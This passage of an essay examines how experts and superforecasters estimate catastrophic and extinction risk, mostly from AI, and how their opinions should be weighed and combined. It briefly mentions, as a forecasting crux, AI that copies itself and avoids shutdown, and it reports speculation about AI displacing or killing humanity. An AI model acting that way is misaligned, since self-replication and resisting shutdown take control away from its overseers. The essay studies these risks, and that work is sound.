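Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. Participants looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about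 21.5, on average.

The researchers give an example of how informative the better questions were to one person. Suppose a concerned participant starts at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate falls to 6.2% if it happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't, so she considers a large change possible but unlikely.

The camps agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human well-being very low. Much of their disagreement about this century was about speed, since the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045,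 and the sceptics by 2450.

The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Someone who predicts extinction needs strong evidence if slow change is normal, whereas someone who predicts safety needs it if more intelligent species usually displace others.

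One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary put the burden of proof on the concerned group because it predicted a break with history, and suggested that this was why the group relied on long arguments. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument should lose credibility when it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. The accuracy results make this reply less convincing for AI, where superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did. But the concerned group's argument also depends on what goals AI systems will have and how societies will respond, which the resolved questions did not test.

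Many sceptics took the risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of most people dying than to a 25% chance.

### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

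On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. If AGI arrives before 2100, their median forecast for its arrival is 2047, and the experts' is 2050. They expect AI to reach 80% reliability by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while experts expect this by 2030. Someone who dismisses warnings about AI because superforecasters expect slow progress is relying on old forecasts.

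Both groups may still be underestimating the pace. At the start of the survey, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a human expert about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

People can expect AI to be powerful without expecting disaster. About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters thought AI would have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

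A second recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives much more alarming figures. It covered 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each type of risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

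The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments take no extra precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical and cost-effective precautions, that average fell to 12%, and five types remained above 10%.

However, the Delphi study counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The XPT required about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that estimates for 2030 from forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Most events that meet the Delphi study's definition would leave civilisation intact, so its figures are weak evidence about the chance of a civilisational catastrophe.

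### Wording and missing answers

The form of a question can change the answer. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. In the comments on the announcement of the XPT, one reader asked whether the experts' estimates had the same problem. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader replied that even a thousandfold effect would transform the results. Another reader suspected that the examples of rare events shown with the question mattered more than the switch to odds.

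Even professional survey designers can ask a confusing question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to consider slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a critical post, objects that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. The question also asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each scenario as the best match. Someone certain that 60% would choose "slow" should therefore have answered 60%, even though she was certain that "slow" would win. The comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised its report after critics pointed out that such answers are not probabilities.

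People who repeat a figure can also leave out whose estimate it was. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that was the median for AI experts. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

Non-response can bias a survey if the people who answer differ from those who don't. The Delphi researchers could track invitations to 826 experts, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Suppose the 20% who respond give an average risk of 20%, and the other 80% would have said 2%. The survey would report 20%, but the average for everyone would be 5.6%. Nobody knows whether the real difference is this large, because the missing experts gave no answers.

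Critics have made the same complaint about AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. The group published its latest results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, seven months before AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The results are therefore a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

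Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing the frequency of similar past events, a reliable theory, or her own judgement. They find no suitable past events, and theories do not help much either. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people could control AGI.

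That leaves forecasters with only their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor say the explanations XPT participants gave contained the same kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They do not think a good record on other questions makes such guesses credible.

They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring method, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster unsure between several low figures has a reason to choose a higher one. Published medians may also influence later forecasters, so agreement could grow without new evidence.

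Narayanan and Kapoor are right that precise figures can make a guess look like a measurement. Their argument that forecasters overestimate the risk is weaker. They find the reasons why forecasters might underestimate it less persuasive, and deliberately leave them out because they think people who want to restrict AI should have to justify their figures. But who bears the burden of proof has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high or too low. They also prefer superforecasters' estimates to those of AI experts, citing earlier research in which superforecasters were more accurate. In the 2025 results, superforecasters were no more accurate overall, and the experts were more accurate on AI progress.

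Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know this. The reader agreed with their recommendation of policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, but wanted those policies to be useful if the risk were high as well. Whether governments can act sensibly on very rough probabilities is a separate question.

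Beard and colleagues view numerical estimates more favourably, because people need a way to compare hazards when setting priorities among them. They reviewed 66 sources that estimated the probability of such catastrophes. About 45% of these, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. The team also rated the available methods on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication.

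| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar reasoning | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys that combine opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
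| Structured discussion, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

These ratings are informal judgements too, but the review gives good reasons not to trust a figure just because it comes from a model. For example, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance that laboratory work on influenza will start a pandemic by multiplying the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that containment then fails. Fouchier used the same model, but his result differed from theirs by a factor of more than 10 million.

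Careful questioning can also bring out views that experts would not otherwise give. David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists whether a natural disease could kill a billion people, and many said it never could. He challenged them to name a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then asked what properties such a disease would need. Their answers then agreed reasonably well. Only one still thought it impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always be enough to stop it. None would let Manheim quote them, because they feared for their reputations. Someone who heard only their public statements could have mistaken their silence for a consensus that there was no danger.

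Beard and colleagues recommended more structured methods, especially for AI. The XPT and the Delphi study have since used such methods, and readers can now see many of the reasons behind the figures. But the XPT participants remained divided, and the Delphi experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. Beard and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty in their review, citing a study of sea-level rise in which structured questioning measured the experts' uncertainty without removing it.

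Another recommendation is to report the likelihood of a result separately from confidence in the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An astronomer and an AI researcher might both put the risk of some disaster at 1 in 1,000. The astronomer could have high confidence because she has counted thousands of smaller impacts, while the AI researcher could have low confidence because her figure depends mainly on her own judgement. New evidence should usually change the AI researcher's estimate much more than the astronomer's.

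## Whose opinion should count, and how should opinions be combined?

Anyone who reports what "the experts" think about a possible catastrophe has to decide whose opinions to count and how to combine them into one figure. Either decision can change that figure severalfold.

### Five kinds of expert

Scientists who study a hazard, such as volcanologists and virologists, know how it works and how often smaller versions occur, but they usually know much less about whether people could keep farming and governing themselves after a catastrophe. Frightening results may bring them grants and attention, which could push their estimates up. Fear of looking foolish could push their public estimates down, and it is why the infectious disease specialists David Manheim questioned refused to let him quote them. Scientists whose own experiments create the danger have another reason to give low estimates,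 because a high one might lead a government to stop their work.

People who build a technology know what it can do now and have a fair idea of what it will do next, but that doesn't tell them how armies, criminals or governments will use it. Engineers who expect a disaster may leave or never join, so those who remain could be unusually optimistic, and their income depends on the technology. But builders can also profit from alarm. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen suspects some chief executives of wanting rules that would protect their companies from new competitors. Temperament may matter as much as money. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the current boom in AI, thinks mood separates the optimists from the pessimists, and attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

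Risk analysts estimate how often complicated systems fail by listing the steps that would lead to an accident and multiplying their estimated probabilities. This works well when engineers have records of how often each part breaks, but poorly when nobody has seen some of the steps happen. An analyst who overlooks a route to disaster will underestimate the risk. She may also be working for an organisation that wants permission to go ahead.

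Superforecasters are good at starting from past frequencies, and their careers usually don't depend on a particular hazard. But they earned their reputation on short-term questions, where expecting little change is often right. Choosing forecasters by that record could favour those who underestimate sharp breaks with the past.

Scholars of existential risk compare hazards and know the arguments about each, including some that specialists in a single hazard have never read. However, few people choose this career unless they already think the danger is serious. Someone paid to look for ways civilisation could end will probably find more of them than reasons it would survive, and a high estimate makes her work seem more important. When such a scholar dismisses a hazard, her opinion is therefore stronger evidence than when she warns of one.

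### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could be justified in trusting one of two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of the two experts' competence (including their formal credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

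Goldman's definition of an expert requires someone to have more true beliefs about a subject than most people, to know a substantial amount about it, and to be able to use that knowledge to answer new questions. Someone who avoids a few popular mistakes about extinction but knows little else doesn't qualify. Goldman also separates the main questions in a field from questions about what evidence exists and what leading researchers make of it. A person who has mastered only the second kind is an expert in a weak sense. Scholars of existential risk can easily be experts in this sense. It is much less clear whether anyone is an expert in the strong sense on the probability of extinction, because that would require mostly true beliefs about the answer.

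Novices can rarely judge experts' arguments directly, because only a specialist could check many of the premises. Goldman thinks a novice may still learn something from watching a debate. If one expert answers all her opponent's points and he answers none of hers, she probably knows more. Suppose two scientists argue about nuclear winter, and one says rain would wash the soot out within weeks. If the other explains why it would not, and the first has no reply, a listener who can't check the explanation still has some reason to trust the second. Quick, polished replies are weaker evidence of expertise, because people can learn to debate well without knowing much about the subject.

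Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, because established authorities certify people who accept what the field regards as its basic facts and methods. Credentials are therefore a poor guide when the whole field may be wrong, or when a hazard is so new that no one awards credentials in it. American courts have faced a similar difficulty. Under the governing test from 1923 to 1993, they admitted scientific testimony only if its underlying principle was generally accepted in its field, so a scientist warning of a danger that nobody else had studied would have struggled to meet it. The Supreme Court has since made general acceptance one of four criteria, none of them essential.

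Some philosophers doubt that this approach helps much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves, but is also pessimistic about their working out which expert to believe. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi questions the value of experts altogether, citing evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices' and show much the same biases. That conclusion is too sweeping for forecasts related to catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 accuracy study, educated members of the public did far worse than either experts or superforecasters.

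### Experts outside their own fields

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for campaigning against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested this and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as an example of someone who is competent in one field but passes judgement in another where he lacks competence.

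Trespassing is hard to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridised questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. One of his examples is what killed the dinosaurs, which concerns geologists and climatologists as well as palaeontologists. Whether a technology will end civilisation is also a hybridised question, so almost everyone who answers it confidently is trespassing in some field. An engineer may lack evidence about politics, and a political scientist may be unable to interpret the engineering. Ballantyne thinks experts in this position can investigate the question, but should usually either learn the other field or become less confident.

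He considers three excuses a trespasser might offer: that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, that her own evidence already settles the question, or that her skills carry over. An AI researcher could offer the first by arguing that politics is irrelevant because a superhuman system would overpower any government. That may be true, but she would need to know something about governments to be sure. The second excuse is hard to believe when informed people still dispute the question.

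Skills sometimes carry over to new problems. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment in which schoolboys in Cincinnati shot at a target under water. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. But the same principle applied at both depths. A superforecaster who moves from forecasting elections to forecasting extinction has less reason to expect the same principles to apply, and Ballantyne warns that people who fail to transfer a skill often believe they have succeeded.

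Experts can stay within their fields by making conditional claims. Suppose specialists in international relations give a 10% chance of a large nuclear war this century, atmospheric scientists give a 50% chance that such a war would darken the sky for years, and specialists in food and government give a 20% chance that organised civilisation would then end. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that civilisation ends this way. Each group has judged only the step it knows about, but whoever decided that these were the right three steps had to go beyond their own field.

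*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne doesn't explain who assigns a question to one group rather than another, and that he overlooks the benefits of crossing boundaries between fields. This matters for new hazards such as the atomic bomb, which physicists understood better than explosives experts did. Ballantyne's idea is a good reason to doubt a confident outsider, but it can't show which field a question belongs to.

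### When no field exists

Some questions may belong to no field, as Karnofsky said of his own forecasts about AI. He advises readers to ask whether such a forecast has better arguments or more trustworthy supporters than the many other claims that some cause has global stakes. Readers then still face Goldman's problem, but they have fewer ways to solve it because they have no credentials to check and no neutral experts to count.

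He also argues against ignoring claims that lack expert support. Some people will presumably live in the most important century in history, and he distrusts any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. But any cautious rule will sometimes reject a rare claim that is true, as Hume's did for the Indian prince. To decide whether a rule is too cautious, we also need to know how many false claims it rejects.

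Fisher and Severini give a more specific reason to think that AI researchers have limited authority on AI's long-term future. They argue that forecasts of a transformed society depend on three questions that technical knowledge can't settle: whether a machine could be intelligent in a way people could recognise, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stagnate. The United Nations Secretary-General responded to the 2023 statement on extinction from AI as if it were the warning of the experts as a whole, although they were deeply divided. Fisher and Severini want philosophers, historians of technology and political theorists to take part, but they admit that academics in these subjects have mostly neglected such questions.

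They are right that a forecast about society in 2100 is not a technical result, but they go too far in saying that people who expect AGI soon must believe that technology will keep progressing exponentially. A few more years of progress at the recent rate might be enough. AI experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the AI results that have since occurred, so knowledge of the technology seems to help with forecasting the next few years, even if it helps less with the rest of the century. Including historians on a panel would add relevant knowledge, but they have no record of accurate forecasts about AI either.

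### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

When there are no credentials to rely on, people often defer to whoever has thought about a question longest. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argues against deferring in this way to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had publicly written that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's estimates should get no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has spent a long time on the subject.

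Garfinkel's evidence is a series of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and to lead to extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using deep insights and little computing power to create an AI that could rapidly improve itself. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel adds that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the risk of disaster at around 50%, based on arguments that still had important gaps.

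Garfinkel calls these examples "cherry-picked" and says a complete review would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he has never asked people to defer to him. Some of the other cases count as failures only if particular criticisms of his arguments are correct, which is a matter of opinion. A few chosen failures cannot show how often someone is right, but they are better evidence of a specific habit. The nanotechnology forecast closely resembles his later one about AI, and Garfinkel understands that it was a large part of the reason for founding Yudkowsky's institute.

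One commenter replied that a mixed record comes with doing original work. People with cleaner records have often made no bold claims, and many researchers have since moved towards Yudkowsky's views. Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker is different from giving accurate probabilities. This seems right, because someone can be the first to notice a danger and still exaggerate it. A reader might therefore consider that person's arguments carefully but discount their figures.

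The commenter also thought that the discount would rarely matter. If a researcher is 90% confident and 45% would be more reasonable, a project that depends on her being right loses only half its expected value, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. Another commenter pointed out that the discount does matter when the figure is extreme. Preventing extinction by a pandemic is useful in half of all cases if AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but in only 1 case in 10,000 if the chance is 99.99%. A funder choosing between the two hazards therefore needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

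Scoring people by their public mistakes also rewards those who say little or repeat the prevailing opinion. If everyone then defers to them, the group's estimate may depend on people who were themselves deferring to others.

### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

Once a listener has chosen her experts, she still has to combine their figures. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the concerned group ended with a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The linear average is simple:

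(20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2 = 10.06%

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, because 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A probability of 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. For two estimates, the geometric mean is the square root of their product:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

Converting these odds back into a probability gives about 1.7%, roughly a sixth of the linear average.

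The linear average is correct if exactly one of the two figures is the right one to hold and the listener thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. The geometric mean suits cases where both groups have tried to estimate the same quantity and each is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by that factor. An answer between the two in order of magnitude is then a sensible guess. The two averages also change by different amounts when one side revises its figure.

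| Estimates | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 40% and 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% and 0.00012% | 10.0% | 0.055% |

If the sceptics lower their estimate a thousandfold, the linear average hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to about a thirtieth of its previous value. If even one person gives an estimate of exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the others estimate.

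The geometric mean of odds can also give a different answer when a listener divides a question into parts. Suppose Anna gives a 20% chance of extinction from AI and a 1% chance of extinction from anything else, while Ben gives 0.1% and 1%. Combining their figures for each cause gives about 1.6% and 1%, which add up to 2.6%. Combining their totals of 21% and 1.1% gives 5.2%. The linear average gives 11.05% either way.

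However, the linear average gives different results depending on whether opinions are averaged before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both groups accept that some discovery is ten times more probable if a catastrophe is coming. The concerned group should move from 20% to about 71%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to about 1.2%, which makes the new average 36%. Applying the same likelihood ratio to the old average of 10% gives 53%. The figures differ because the new average still weights the groups equally, although the concerned group had given the discovery a higher probability, which is a reason to trust that group more. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 15% in either order.

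The linear average is easier to defend for these two groups. They disagreed largely because they made different assumptions about how the world changes, so it is more plausible that one group is roughly right than that both misjudged the same quantity by similar factors. But this argument supports 10% only if you give the groups equal weight.

### Expert opinions as evidence

Averages of either kind always lie between the highest and lowest estimates, but the right estimate sometimes lies outside that range. Suppose two experts start with a credence of 1 in 1,000 that a virus could cause a catastrophe. One studies how it spreads and the other how it kills, and each then reports a credence of 1%, which means each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, a listener should multiply the original odds by both ratios, which gives a probability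 of about 9%. Any average would give 1%, which would be right only if the two experts had relied on the same evidence.

In principle, a listener can treat every expert's estimate this way, by asking how much more likely the expert would be to give that figure if the claim were true than if it were false. Her answer should account for how she came to hear from the expert. The organisers of the 2023 project sought out people who were worried about AI, so the high estimates these people gave are almost no evidence about AI, although their reasons might be.

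Experts' mistakes can also be correlated, meaning that when one is too high, the others tend to be too high as well. Lewis compares independent opinions to repeated readings from a poor thermometer. The expected error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so ten readings cut it to about a third and a hundred to a tenth. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth only this many independent ones:

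n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.1, a hundred experts provide about as much information as nine independent ones. If it is 0.5, they provide about as much as two, and a million experts would provide hardly more.

Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a listener knows what the guru thinks, his followers' agreement gives her no further evidence. According to Worsnip, Lackey replies that real experts are seldom so uncritical. They check some of one another's work before repeating it, so their agreement adds some evidence.

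### Counting oneself twice

A person who combines other people's opinions with her own can easily count her own twice. In Lewis's oak example, Adam might settle on 0.6, halfway between his 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.4, then move back up to 0.7 because of the leaves, which his 0.8 already took into account. This gives his view three times the weight of hers. If the two original figures are equally likely to be correct, it also raises the average squared error from 0.04 to 0.05.

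Averaging opinions can also count the same one twice. A woman reads a book by an engineer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and she comes to agree. If she then averages her view with the engineer's and a sceptic's 2%, she gets 14%. Counting each source once gives 11%. She should include her own view only if it rests on evidence or reasoning that the others have not already supplied.

Lewis mentions a milder form of modesty, suggested by Nick Beckstead, that uses "elite common sense" as a prior. A person starts from what well-informed people generally think and needs a good reason to move away from it. Beckstead's proposal makes it easier to act on a new argument than Lewis's own view does. If well-informed people put a risk at 1%, someone who finds an argument with a likelihood ratio of 10 can move to about 9%.

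She should do so only if the argument is new to well-informed people. If they have already heard it and still say 1%, multiplying by 10 counts it twice. Beckstead's prior is also less useful for a hazard that few people have considered, because people's common sense about it may be only a first impression.

### Whom to include

No formula can determine whose opinions belong in the average. The equal numbers on each side of the 2023 project don't mean that informed opinion divides evenly. Weighting the two medians differently changes the result considerably.

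| Weight on the concerned group | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

The highest figure in the table is about 30 times the lowest, though both come from the same two estimates. Leaving out one group or the other would widen the range to 0.12%–20%.

Goldman's criteria help to exclude people who are plainly ignorant or biased, but they don't rank the rest. A listener who cares most about measured accuracy will favour superforecasters, one who cares most about understanding the technology will favour its builders, and one who wants people who have studied the arguments for extinction will favour scholars of existential risk. A listener could give each group some weight, but she would have to judge the weights herself, and she might choose them to reach the answer she already preferred. One safeguard is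 to choose the experts and their weights before looking at what the experts say.

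## What if the argument itself is mistaken?

Experts' estimates usually depend on arguments, which can contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. When an estimate is extremely low or high, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the estimate itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how large this effect can be.

### One in a billion becomes one in a million

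Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. This is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The authors cannot fully allow for mistakes they don't know they have made, but a reader can. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is one in a billion according to the report. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, and the first adds only about one in a billion. On these estimates, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would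 be far more likely that the argument was flawed than that it was sound and a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred.

The same applies to reports that call a catastrophe impossible. They show only that it is impossible if everything they assume is true.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. It is usually far below 1, though a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. A reasonable starting estimate is the probability the reader would have given before she saw the report, since a worthless argument should leave her view roughly unchanged. Her prior therefore still matters, even after an expert has given her a precise figure.

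For moderate risks, the correction is too small to notice. Ord and colleagues give the example of an estimate that moves from 10% to 10.001%. The correction is also too small to matter when the harm is minor, as with an extra one in a million chance of a house fire.

### Theories, models and calculations

Ord and his co-authors estimate the chance of a flaw by dividing an argument into its theory, model and calculations. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity and a model. The model includes the asteroid's position and speed and leaves out whatever she thinks she can ignore, such as the pull of distant planets. She then does the calculations. The theory and model only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory of gravity is not exactly right, but it is accurate enough for most asteroids.

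If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is, and C that the calculations are correct, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Someone who is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model and 99.9% sure of the calculations should be about 98.8% sure of the whole argument, which leaves a 1.2% chance of a flaw.

Calculations go wrong surprisingly often. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Studies suggest that 1–2% of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dosing error, even though such a mistake can kill a patient. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, and audits have found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets.

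A model can be wrong even when the theory behind it is right. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but they left out of their model the reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied much of the energy.

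A theory can be wrong too. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory left out the heat produced by radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about, and the Earth's true age is more than a hundred times his higher figure.

None of these examples gives the error rate for reports on catastrophic risk. Most spreadsheet errors don't change the conclusion, and physicists checking whether an experiment could destroy the Earth have more time than a nurse preparing a dose. A more relevant measure is how often journals retract papers. One analysis of biomedical research found a rate of about 6 in 100,000, but estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction.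 Given these figures, 1 in 1,000 seems a reasonable guess for the chance that a careful report contains a serious flaw.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists faced this problem in the summer of 1942, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If each reaction released enough heat to cause more, fusion could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe checked the idea and concluded that it was extremely unlikely, and the Manhattan Project tested the first bomb in July 1945.

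Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a Los Alamos report dated 1946. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists assumed a deliberately high rate. Even at that rate, the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it, so the reactions would die out. But they ended the report by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

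This was a sensible way to treat the result. The authors thought their argument was sound but knew it depended on a model nobody had tested. Castle Bravo, designed at the same laboratory, shows their caution was justified, because expert physicists working on a dangerous experiment overlooked an important nuclear reaction. The atmosphere didn't ignite, but that doesn't tell us how reliable the calculation was, because a badly flawed argument for safety would usually have been followed by the same outcome.

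### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at very high energies. Before it started, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth, and a few went to court to stop it. One fear was that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet. Another was that it would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A third was that it would create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand through the universe and destroy everything.

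The simplest argument that particle accelerators are safe is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit planets and stars. As *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains, defenders of accelerators reasoned that if such collisions were dangerous, they would have destroyed the Moon and other bodies long ago.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) quantifies this argument. Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with enough energy to match an LHC collision have hit it. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors over their planned lifetimes. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun. This is strong evidence against vacuum bubbles, because a bubble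 that formed even in a distant galaxy billions of years ago would have consumed much of the visible universe by now.

For strangelets, the review relied mainly on experiments. Measurements from an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, fitted a simple model of how particles form. The model implied that, if strangelets exist at all, the LHC would be less likely to make them than RHIC had been.

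The cosmic-ray argument has a gap for black holes. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so anything the collision makes keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams collide head-on, so a black hole could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. Giddings and Mangano (2008) tried to close this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They gave several separate reasons to think the collider was safe, and all of them would have to fail before a black hole could threaten the Earth.

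| Reason for safety | What would have to be true for it to fail |
|---|---|
| Gravity is too weak for the LHC to make black holes | Space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at tiny distances |
| Tiny black holes decay almost instantly | Hawking's theory of black hole radiation and more general quantum arguments are wrong |
| Most stable black holes would have an electric charge, so the Earth and Sun would already have stopped many made by cosmic rays, without harm | Black holes can lose their charge without decaying |
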